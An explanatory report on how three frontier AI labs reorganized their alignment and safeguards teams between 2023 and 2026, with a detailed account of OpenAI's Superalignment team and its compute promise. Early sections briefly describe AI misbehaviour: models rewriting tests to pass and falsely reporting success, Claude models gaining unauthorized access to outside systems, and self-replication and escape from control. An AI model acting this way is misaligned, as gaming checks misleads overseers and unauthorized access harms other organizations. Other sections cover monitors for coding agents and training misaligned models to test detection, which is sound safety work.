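# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reorganized alignment and safeguards work, 2023 to 2026

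## Alignment work, safeguards work and who did them in 2023

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the largest are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Each employs people to keep its models from causing harm, mostly through alignment work and safeguards work. Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend and not act harmfully on its own. Safeguards work consists of the policies, filters, monitoring and enforcement meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm.

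Between 2023 and 2026, all three labs reorganized their alignment and safeguards teams. They dissolved some, merged or enlarged others, and moved a few to another part of the company. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted ten months. A common account of these years is that the labs were moving people from alignment work to safeguards work. To judge whether they were, and why, we first need to know who did what at the end of 2023, before most of the changes.

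### Two kinds of safety work

A model asked to repair software so that it passes its tests may fail to find the fault, rewrite the tests so that they pass anyway, and report success. Alignment work includes preventing this kind of cheating on a harmless request. Safeguards work aims to prevent a model from complying with harmful requests, such as a request for full, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

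Safeguards work addresses harm by people who misuse a model, while alignment work addresses harm that originates with the model itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) places the prevention of dangerous use under safeguards, and ensuring that its models "do not autonomously cause harm" under alignment. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) similarly separates the risk that malicious people misuse a frontier model from the risk that the model takes harmful actions nobody intended, through "failures of alignment". Both companies treat model theft as part of a third field, security.

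Alignment work is mostly machine-learning research. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team until mid-2023. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), the team's research had three parts: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research themselves. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that this method is limited because people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. The researchers therefore planned to use AI systems to help with the rating, and to search automatically for bad behavior and for its traces inside the model. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see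 whether their tests would catch them.

Alignment failures have since had effects outside the labs. By 2026, Anthropic's alignment researchers were publishing on four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Safeguards work is more like policing a social network. By autumn 2023 Anthropic was running classifiers, separate models that read users' prompts and flag those that break its Acceptable Use Policy, and it could act on flagged prompts automatically and in real time (Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*). Staff decided the edge cases, audited the classifiers and kept adjusting the rules that trigger action (Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*). In May 2023 the company had also advertised for an investigator to devise new ways of detecting abuse and to identify the people behind it (Anthropic's *Trust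 and Safety Threat Investigator*, 2023).

### Work that belongs to both

A good deal of safety work does not sort so easily, and three activities matter most.

A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or could act dangerously itself. OpenAI arranged tests of both sorts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and described them to the British government in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023). To test for misuse, testers put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but OpenAI judged that access to the model alone was still not enough for someone to obtain a weapon. To test what the model might do by itself, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether early versions of GPT-4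 could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it.

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) turned such tests into a procedure, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It named four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff would grade a model in each category, from "low" to "critical". They would first test versions without protections, including some fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and then test the model with its protections in place. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium", and would stop developing one that still scored "critical". Grades of this kind are capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a lab's own policy requires stronger protections. The autonomy category could concern both safeguards and alignment work. OpenAI tracked autonomy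 because it lets people run misuse at scale and because a model would need it to escape the company's control.

**Training a model to refuse** uses alignment methods for safeguards work. After outside experts tested GPT-4's hacking skills, OpenAI trained the model further to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Refusal training changes the model itself, while a classifier runs outside the model and can block a request that the model would have answered.

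Whether teaching a model to refuse harmful requests counts as alignment depends partly on whose goals the model is supposed to share. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) defines alignment as making AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. By that definition, a model that helps a user poison someone is aligned. If alignment instead means acting as the developer intends, the same model is misaligned, and teaching it to refuse is both alignment work and a safeguard.

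**Policy on distressed users** fits poorly under either alignment or safeguards. A user in a mental-health crisis is not attacking anything, and a careless reply can do damage even if the model has no aim of its own. Somebody at the lab has to write a policy on what a good reply looks like, turn it into training data and check how the trained model behaves. At OpenAI, much of this work falls to the Safety Systems team. OpenAI's job advertisement for a safety engineer there describes internal tools that connect policy, data and model training, including for mental health and the protection of vulnerable users. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy, and Anthropic lists psychological harm among the five dimensions the team considers.

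Job titles and organization charts are a poor guide to who does alignment work and who does safeguards work. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a senior researcher in "safety oversight" to work on both misuse and misalignment.

### Why labs separate the teams, and what the teams need

Labs still divide the work between teams, most obviously because it requires different skills. People who trace networks of fraudulent accounts share little training with people who study the inside of a neural network. Their schedules also differ, since enforcement staff respond to what users did this week, while alignment researchers may be preparing for a model that does not exist yet. In its *OpenAI safety update*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had to succeed at safety "across multiple time horizons".

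Companies also start new teams when they notice a new problem. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Aleksander Madry said, "In academia, you start a committee; in industry, you start a team." Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, was then building the team that would run OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations.

Companies and their critics disagree about whether safety work should have a separate team. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread safety and responsibility staff across their organizations, and that the companies defended this as better than isolating the work. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the surest way to get resources and a say in decisions. These resources are mainly people, computing power and access to models still in training.

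The labs draw on one pool of talent. When OpenAI founded Superalignment, most of Leike's earlier team joined it, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also appealed to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Researchers who can make that switch can also leave alignment for safeguards work or building products.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI budgets computing power (time on the specialized chips that train and run models) at quarterly meetings, and that researchers with new projects can ask for extra "flex" capacity between meetings. An alignment team that wants to train its own experimental models has to compete for computing power this way, which is why OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its secured computing power on superintelligence alignment attracted notice. A team that reviews abuse reports depends far more on staff and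 records of user activity.

A safety team can change more about a model if it has access during training. Staff who first see a model after training can put filters around it, but it is late to change how the developers trained it. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Access was still an issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web.

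Managers grant all of these things, so a team's reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to, matters as much as its name. But Anthropic expects that many of its 2026 safety goals will require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

### The teams at the end of 2023

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to outline their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains. The responses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most comparable record from the period. The companies were describing themselves to a government they had reason to impress, so the responses are better evidence of what a team was for than of how much it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no headcounts for their safety teams.

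Anthropic gave the least detail of the three about its structure. Its 2023 letter, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, lists six teams involved in safety research: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. It also mentions an unnamed former British official who was about to start a team for "frontier threats" red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 descriptions for the remits of Alignment and Interpretability because the letter gives little more than their names. Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Analyst* (2023), a December job posting, gives more detail on Trust & Safety and mentions separate groups for policy enforcement, policy design and responsible deployment.

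A blank cell means that the public documents behind the table name no leader.

| Lab | Team | Leader | Remit | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Aligning AI much smarter than people | Alignment |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems | Lilian Weng (probable) | Safe deployment of current models | Mixed, mainly safeguards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Measuring and forecasting catastrophic risks | Mixed: dangerous-capability evaluation |
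| Anthropic | Alignment | | Keeping models helpful, honest and harmless | Alignment |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | | Studying how models work internally | Alignment |
| Anthropic | Trust and Safety | | Enforcing the use policy, detecting abuse | Safeguards |
| Anthropic | Frontier threats red teaming (about to form) | | Red teaming for frontier threats | Mixed: dangerous-capability evaluation |
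| Google DeepMind | Teams on alignment, interpretability and causality | | Aligning more advanced systems to human interests | Alignment |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous-capability evaluation team | | Tests on biosecurity, cyberattack, persuasion and self-replication | Mixed: dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible Development and Innovation | | Ethics and safety assessments of models | Mixed |
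| Google DeepMind | Robustness and verification team | | Watermarking, privacy, failure analysis | Mixed, mainly safeguards |

The Next Web reports that Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, so she was probably already head a few months earlier.

The label for Safety Systems is the most debatable entry, because Madry and Bloomberg described the division of work among OpenAI's three teams differently. Madry divided it by the source of harm. Safety Systems dealt with "bad people" exploiting OpenAI's products, Superalignment with "bad AIs", and Preparedness with what people might do with AI as it grew more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, published the same month, divided it by the model's stage of development. Safety Systems covered current products, Preparedness the most advanced unreleased models, and Superalignment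 powerful systems that were still hypothetical. Madry's description makes Safety Systems a safeguards team, while Bloomberg's makes it responsible for anything that might go wrong with a released model, including the model's own conduct. Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered model alignment as well as dangerous-capability evaluations, which favors the broader reading. A researcher who moved from Superalignment to Safety Systems may therefore have continued to do alignment work, but on models already in use.

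Google DeepMind's rows also show little enforcement work, but that is because other parts of Google did much of it. Google used automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its policies on Bard, its chatbot at the time, and was adding checks on new models to its existing Trust and Safety procedures. Google DeepMind had its own Responsibility and Safety Council, but this was a rotating group of senior leaders rather than a team, and it reviewed other teams' work and recommended whether projects should go ahead. Safeguards staff could therefore join or leave Google DeepMind without changing how many people Google employed to do the work.

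## What counts as a shift from one kind of work to the other

A lab that "shifted from alignment to safeguards" may have reassigned its alignment researchers, or it may only have hired safeguards staff faster. It may also have changed who manages people without changing their work. To tell these apart, we need to look separately at each team's size, remit, reporting line and computing power.

### Four things that can change independently

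The **number of people** means how many staff do each kind of work, whichever team they belong to.

A team's **remit** is the work it is responsible for. Managers can change it without moving anyone. If they tell a group that studies deception in models to spend its time testing filters for the next product launch, the lab loses that group's alignment research, but staff counts by team stay the same because the group keeps its name and members.

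A new reporting line changes who decides the team's budget and priorities, but it doesn't necessarily change anyone's work right away.

A lab can also give an alignment team's **computing power** to other projects, which weakens the team even if nothing else about it changes.

In the strict sense, a lab shifts from alignment to safeguards when it moves people or computing power from alignment work to safeguards work. In a looser sense, it shifts when safeguards work takes up a growing share of its safety staff. One can happen without the other, as an invented example shows.

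### An invented example

Two hypothetical labs each start with 30 people on alignment and 60 on safeguards. Over the next two years, Lab A hires 10 people for alignment and 140 for safeguards, and nobody changes jobs or leaves. Lab B hires nobody and transfers 10 people from alignment to safeguards.

| | Alignment staff | Safeguards staff | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs at the start | 30 | 60 | 33% |
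| Lab A two years later | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| Lab B two years later | 20 | 70 | 22% |

Only Lab B moved staff from alignment to safeguards. It has a third fewer alignment staff than before, while Lab A has a third more, even though alignment's share of staff fell further at Lab A.

Even the full headcounts would not prove that nobody moved at Lab A. It could have reached the same totals by transferring 10 alignment researchers to safeguards and then hiring 20 new ones. To rule that out, we would need to know what happened to individual people. We would also want to know how much computing power the alignment team had. If the total stayed the same while the team grew from 30 to 40 people, computing power per person would have fallen by a quarter.

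A fall in alignment's share of staff does not show that safeguards hiring took resources from alignment, but it is a good reason to ask how the lab set its budget. Lab A filled 14 safeguards jobs for every alignment job, and it would have needed 100 alignment staff to keep alignment's share at a third. If both teams draw on a single safety budget, that hiring could reflect a change in priorities even though nobody moved between teams. But Lab A may just have gained a lot of customers. Some safeguards work grows with the number of users, because more users generate more abuse reports, and alignment research does not depend on traffic in the same way.

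### Five forms of reorganization

The labs' reorganizations took five main forms. The table gives the minimum that each one changes.

| Form | What happens | What it alters | What it can leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | A team ceases to exist as a unit, and its members leave or disperse | The reporting line of those who stay; who holds the remit, if anyone | The number of people doing the work and their computing power, if they carry on elsewhere |
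| Growth | A team gains staff | The number of people on the team | Remit, reporting line, computing power |
| Merger | A team or its management becomes part of a larger unit, and the work continues there | Reporting line | Number of people, remit, computing power |
| Relocation | A whole team moves to another part of the company | Reporting line | Number of people, remit, computing power |
| Temporary reassignment | Managers lend staff to other work for a limited period | The number of people doing each kind of work during that period | The team's official size, remit, reporting line and computing power |

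Of the five, only temporary reassignment takes people off their usual work by definition. Dissolving a team often does so too, but its members can continue the same research under another manager. Growth can hide a transfer, as it did at Lab B, where all of the safeguards team's growth came from alignment. We therefore need to know where a growing team's new members came from.

The forms can overlap, and people disagree about which label applies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said that its research leaders in these areas all reported to its head of safety. The change looks like a dissolution if we ask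 whether the old unit still exists, and like a merger if we ask whether its work continues. The number of people doing this work before and after the change would be more useful than the label, but TNW gives neither figure.

### Hard cases

Some people do both kinds of work at once. A researcher might, for example, build a monitor that catches both users who misuse a model and models that misbehave on their own. OpenAI described a similar system in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. The system reviews the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents, models that write and run code for its employees. It alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or break the company's security and compliance policies. Either the agent or the employee who instructed it could be at fault for a policy breach.

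How we classify such people can change alignment's share of staff as much as a transfer can. If 10 of the 60 safeguards staff in the invented labs build shared monitors, counting them as alignment staff raises alignment's starting share from 33% to 44%, as large a change as Lab B made by transferring 10 people. It is safer to count such staff as mixed, and to trust a conclusion about a shift only if it holds whichever way we count them.

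A team's remit is a better guide to its work than its name. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team existed to explain the company's mission to its own employees, and closing such a team doesn't end any alignment research. A team with "safeguards" in its name may also do research close to alignment. Anthropic, for example, introduced its Safeguards Research Team on its alignment blog.

When a safeguards team starts reporting to an alignment manager, as OpenAI's safety teams did in 2026, only the reporting line has changed. The move could mean that alignment is taking over safeguards or that safeguards work is taking up the attention of alignment's leaders, and the organization chart would look the same either way. The evidence that matters comes from the months after the announcement, when the new manager may change the team's remit or its computing power.

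### The missing headcounts

As of June 2026, none of the three labs appears to have published consistent yearly figures for staff by type of work. Comparing such figures would be the obvious way to look for a shift.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies to list their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of technical staff on each, counting each person once. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, which is close to the distinction between safeguards and alignment. In July 2025 OpenAI replied that it had "multiple teams" and gave no number. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded no survey response from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The question appeared again that December in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic both named teams without giving numbers. They did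 the same in the 2026 edition, which shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

Smaller companies disclosed more, but their figures are hard to compare over time. The Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) called the matter confidential in July 2025, then reported 20 to 30 people across three teams in December and "10+" in a single Safety Center in 2026. The last two figures cover different teams, so the lower one does not necessarily mean a cut. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI reported one team of three people, which did both long-term research and work on safety classifiers.

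One of a few one-off totals comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The groups he described included alignment, guardrails, preparedness, model policy and investigations, so the total doesn't show how staff were divided between alignment and safeguards.

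Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gave a "rough estimate" of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column. OpenAI has about 200 of those staff, more than half, so a narrower definition of safety at OpenAI alone could lower the total a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group, has to estimate even the current total staff of OpenAI and Anthropic because reports are sporadic.

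### What each kind of source can establish

Without headcounts over time, most of the evidence comes from leaked memos, company announcements, statements by people who resigned, job advertisements and the author lists of research papers. They are listed roughly in order of how much weight they deserve as evidence of what happened inside a lab, though a lower-ranked source can be better for a particular question.

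Leaked memos come first because managers write them for employees, who would notice if the new organization chart were wrong. They can also be franker about the reasons. When OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in July 2026, its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In public he described integrating safety with model development but didn't mention those difficulties, at least as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes both statements. But a memo is still a manager's case for a decision, written before anyone knows how the plan worked out, and readers usually see only the lines a reporter chose. Coverage can also make one leak look like several. The PYMNTS article and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving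 as part of company reorganization* both relied on Wired's report, so they count as one source.

A company announcement is good evidence of a team's name, leader and official remit, because employees and reporters can check these easily. It is weaker evidence of the company's motives and of what the company gave up. Companies also have more reason to publicize a new team than to explain how an old one ended, so a history based on announcements will tend to overstate growth.

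People who resign can describe a reorganization from the inside, including whether a team got the resources it expected. Rosie Campbell testified that she left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. Piedmont Exedra reported that members of those teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that Campbell did not see openings for the work she wanted to do. Her account is evidence that a lab can lose people from a field without laying anyone off.

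A former employee's account is still one person's experience. People who leave are probably unhappier than those who stay, and they may know little about other teams. Retellings can also get details wrong. Piedmont Exedra, for example, places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded the team in May of that year.

Job advertisements are most useful as evidence of remits, since they describe the work in some detail. They are also one of the few sources that outsiders can follow over time, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI. But they are weak evidence of how many people a lab employs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing could lead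 to ten hires or none.

The figures on open roles need the same care as Lab A's. In early March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Because these are shares, not counts, both companies could have been adding researchers throughout. Job advertisements also miss much senior hiring, and may miss internal transfers, which are what we are looking for.

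Author lists can show what a named person worked on. If a researcher publishes on interpretability for two years and then on classifiers, that is some evidence of a move. But counting papers by author is the least reliable way to estimate the size of a team. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whose first author worked at one of them. Google merged its Google Brain group into DeepMind in April 2023, so former Brain researchers began to count towards DeepMind without changing what they did.

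Labs also change how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. A drop in alignment papers could therefore reflect more secrecy rather than fewer researchers. Many safeguards staff, such as those who review flagged accounts, have little reason to publish papers, so a lab could double their number without any new names appearing on its papers.

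## The dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team existed from July 2023 to May 2024. Its history is unusually well documented because OpenAI publicly promised the team computing power and several insiders later described what happened.

### A four-year research plan

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no solution, and it thought such systems could arrive within the decade. It gave itself four years to solve the "core technical challenges", and success would require convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved them.

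The team planned to align a superintelligence by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, checking that this system was trustworthy, and then running it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining work. This would take a great deal of computing power, so the promise of it was central to the plan.

OpenAI also separated the new team's work from safeguards. Work on making ChatGPT safer and on preventing misuse, disinformation and similar harms would continue alongside it. Superalignment therefore worked almost entirely on alignment, so tracing its members is a good way to check whether OpenAI was moving alignment researchers to safeguards.

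### What OpenAI promised

The announcement describes the compute commitment in two ways. At the top, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says it will use the 20% over four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expects many teams to contribute.

The South China Morning Post soon described the promise differently, as 20% of the computing power that OpenAI would secure over the next four years. A year later, in a letter to US senators, OpenAI described it as a commitment to AI safety in general.

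| Version | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's opening summary, July 2023 | Computing power secured to date | "This effort", mentioned right after the new team | Not stated |
| OpenAI's fuller wording, July 2023 | Computing power secured to date | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Four years |
| South China Morning Post, 2023 | Computing power secured over the next four years | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
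| OpenAI's letter to senators, July 2024 | Computing power it had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |

The differences are large for a company that keeps buying computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and another 900 by 2027. Under its own wording, it would have had to give alignment 20 units, or 2% of the eventual total. Under the South China Morning Post's reading, it would have had to give 180. OpenAI's wording is the better guide to what it promised, and even that smaller commitment was large by the standards of the time. AIwire quoted Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

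### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known result appeared in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), which addressed the problem of people supervising models smarter than themselves. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model supervised a strong one.

The researchers first trained a weak model, about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, on correct answers to a task. This model then labeled new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They also trained GPT-4 on correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

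GPT-4 usually did better than its teacher, so it had not simply learned to copy the teacher's answers, mistakes included. The researchers measured its improvement over the weak model as a share of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and GPT-4 trained on correct labels gets 90%, a GPT-4 that gets 75% after learning from the weak model has recovered half of the gap.

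On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. The researchers then changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when it disagreed with its teacher. With this change, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. One explanation is that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge from its original training, and the weak labels only had to indicate which task to do.

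The result was encouraging but limited. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, a task closer to how OpenAI actually aligned its models. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors and concludes that the weak model must generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Training the strong model for too long on the weak model's labels also makes it fit the errors in them.

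### The board crisis and the first departures

In November 2023, a few weeks before the paper came out, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to remove him. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Sutskever then signed it too and said he regretted his part, and Altman returned soon after, according to a Bloomberg report published by Daily Maverick, *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024).

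Sutskever left the board but remained an employee until May 2024. Some reports said he was still leading Superalignment remotely, but sources told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving 2023 and no role in directing it (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). If they are right, Leike ran the team alone for about half of its existence. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over computing power.

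Other researchers left before the two leaders did. OpenAI let go of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, though a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Izmailov had already moved off the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* also lists the resignations of William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. Lawfare, however, places Kokotajlo and O'Keefe on OpenAI's governance team, so the number of safety staff who left overstates the loss to Superalignment.

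### May 2024

Sutskever announced on Tuesday, May 14, that he was leaving. Within hours, Leike posted "I resigned." He explained why on Friday in a series of posts on X.

Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for a long time, "until we finally reached a breaking point" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, 2024). Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into preparing for AI that might be more capable than people. He ended by urging its employees to change the culture themselves (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over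 AI safety*, 2024).

In his farewell, which had none of this criticism, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) that is "both safe and beneficial".

That Friday, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate team and was integrating the group into its wider research. John Schulman, another co-founder, would be the scientific lead for alignment.

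OpenAI also said that the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios. If managers had been breaking up the team for weeks, the leaders' resignations did not cause its end, and the breakup may have been one reason they resigned. But Kahn reports that the company told the roughly 25 remaining members about the disbanding only after Leike resigned. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI first moved a few people and formally decided to disband the team later. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to present the end of the team as planned rather than as the result of two embarrassing resignations, and its statement gave no date or details that outsiders could check.

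Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to review its safety processes and make recommendations. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one. In practice it did not replace Superalignment, whose job had been to do research.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. They said the team's share of computing power in the company's quarterly budgets was far below 20%, and executives repeatedly refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about these refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said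 the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources all spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back that equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it.

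Five sources said that the shortage got worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's complaint about "the past few months", but a sixth said that the team had had these problems from the start. If the sixth source is right, the shortage can't have begun as retaliation for Sutskever's vote. All six described a shortage, and Leike had said publicly that there was one.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn doesn't report how much computing power the team received. OpenAI had promised to spend the 20% over four years, and the team lasted only ten months. At an even pace, alignment should have received about 4% of the July 2023 total by then, so even a team exactly on schedule would have been far below 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned the intended schedule, which could have been 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the spending in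 the fourth.

The refused requests are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the shortfall. The shortfall may only mean that OpenAI planned to provide most of the promised 20% of its compute later, although it then disbanded the team. But with nearly all of that compute still to provide, OpenAI would have had little reason to routinely refuse the team's requests.

That summer, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that it would, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not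 for one team. Altman made the same point on X.

Kwon was partly right, because OpenAI did say in its fuller 2023 wording that it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which it had explicitly distinguished from its work on misuse and current products. "AI safety" covers all of these, so under the 2024 description OpenAI could fulfill its promise of computing power for alignment research by using that power to train classifiers or test models for weapons knowledge.

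This is the closest thing in the case to a shift from alignment to safeguards. It changes what counts towards the promise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI moved computing power from alignment to safeguards, because neither Kwon's statement on the commitment nor Altman's post included the figures needed to show that.

### The 2026 trial

Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial two years later, in April and May 2026, in Oakland, California. Sutskever was a witness, and Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Lawyers could have asked both of them under oath about the team's requests for computing power.

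Axios' account of the testimony does not mention the subject, and instead describes a dispute over whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety before money and control. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Since those claims concerned the nonprofit mission, the outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise to alignment researchers.

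### Where the members went

The team's best-known members left OpenAI, and most continued to work on AI. Leike joined Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Schulman, who had taken over alignment in May, left for Anthropic in August. Aschenbrenner left alignment research and started an investment firm.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a paper from the Superalignment team, had twelve authors. By late August 2024, seven of them had left OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. This is a high rate of loss for a paper less than nine months old, but the twelve were not a random sample of the team and included both of its leaders.

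Much less is known about the 25 or so people left on the team when it ended. OpenAI said it had folded them into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. An anonymous source told CNBC that some were going to "multiple other teams" (reprinted in Newsio's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks*, 2024). Kokotajlo, who still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). None of these accounts identifies any researcher's new team.

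### Kokotajlo's estimate

In the same interview, in August 2024, Kokotajlo gave the only available estimate of how many AGI safety staff OpenAI had lost in total. He said about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated their exits, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

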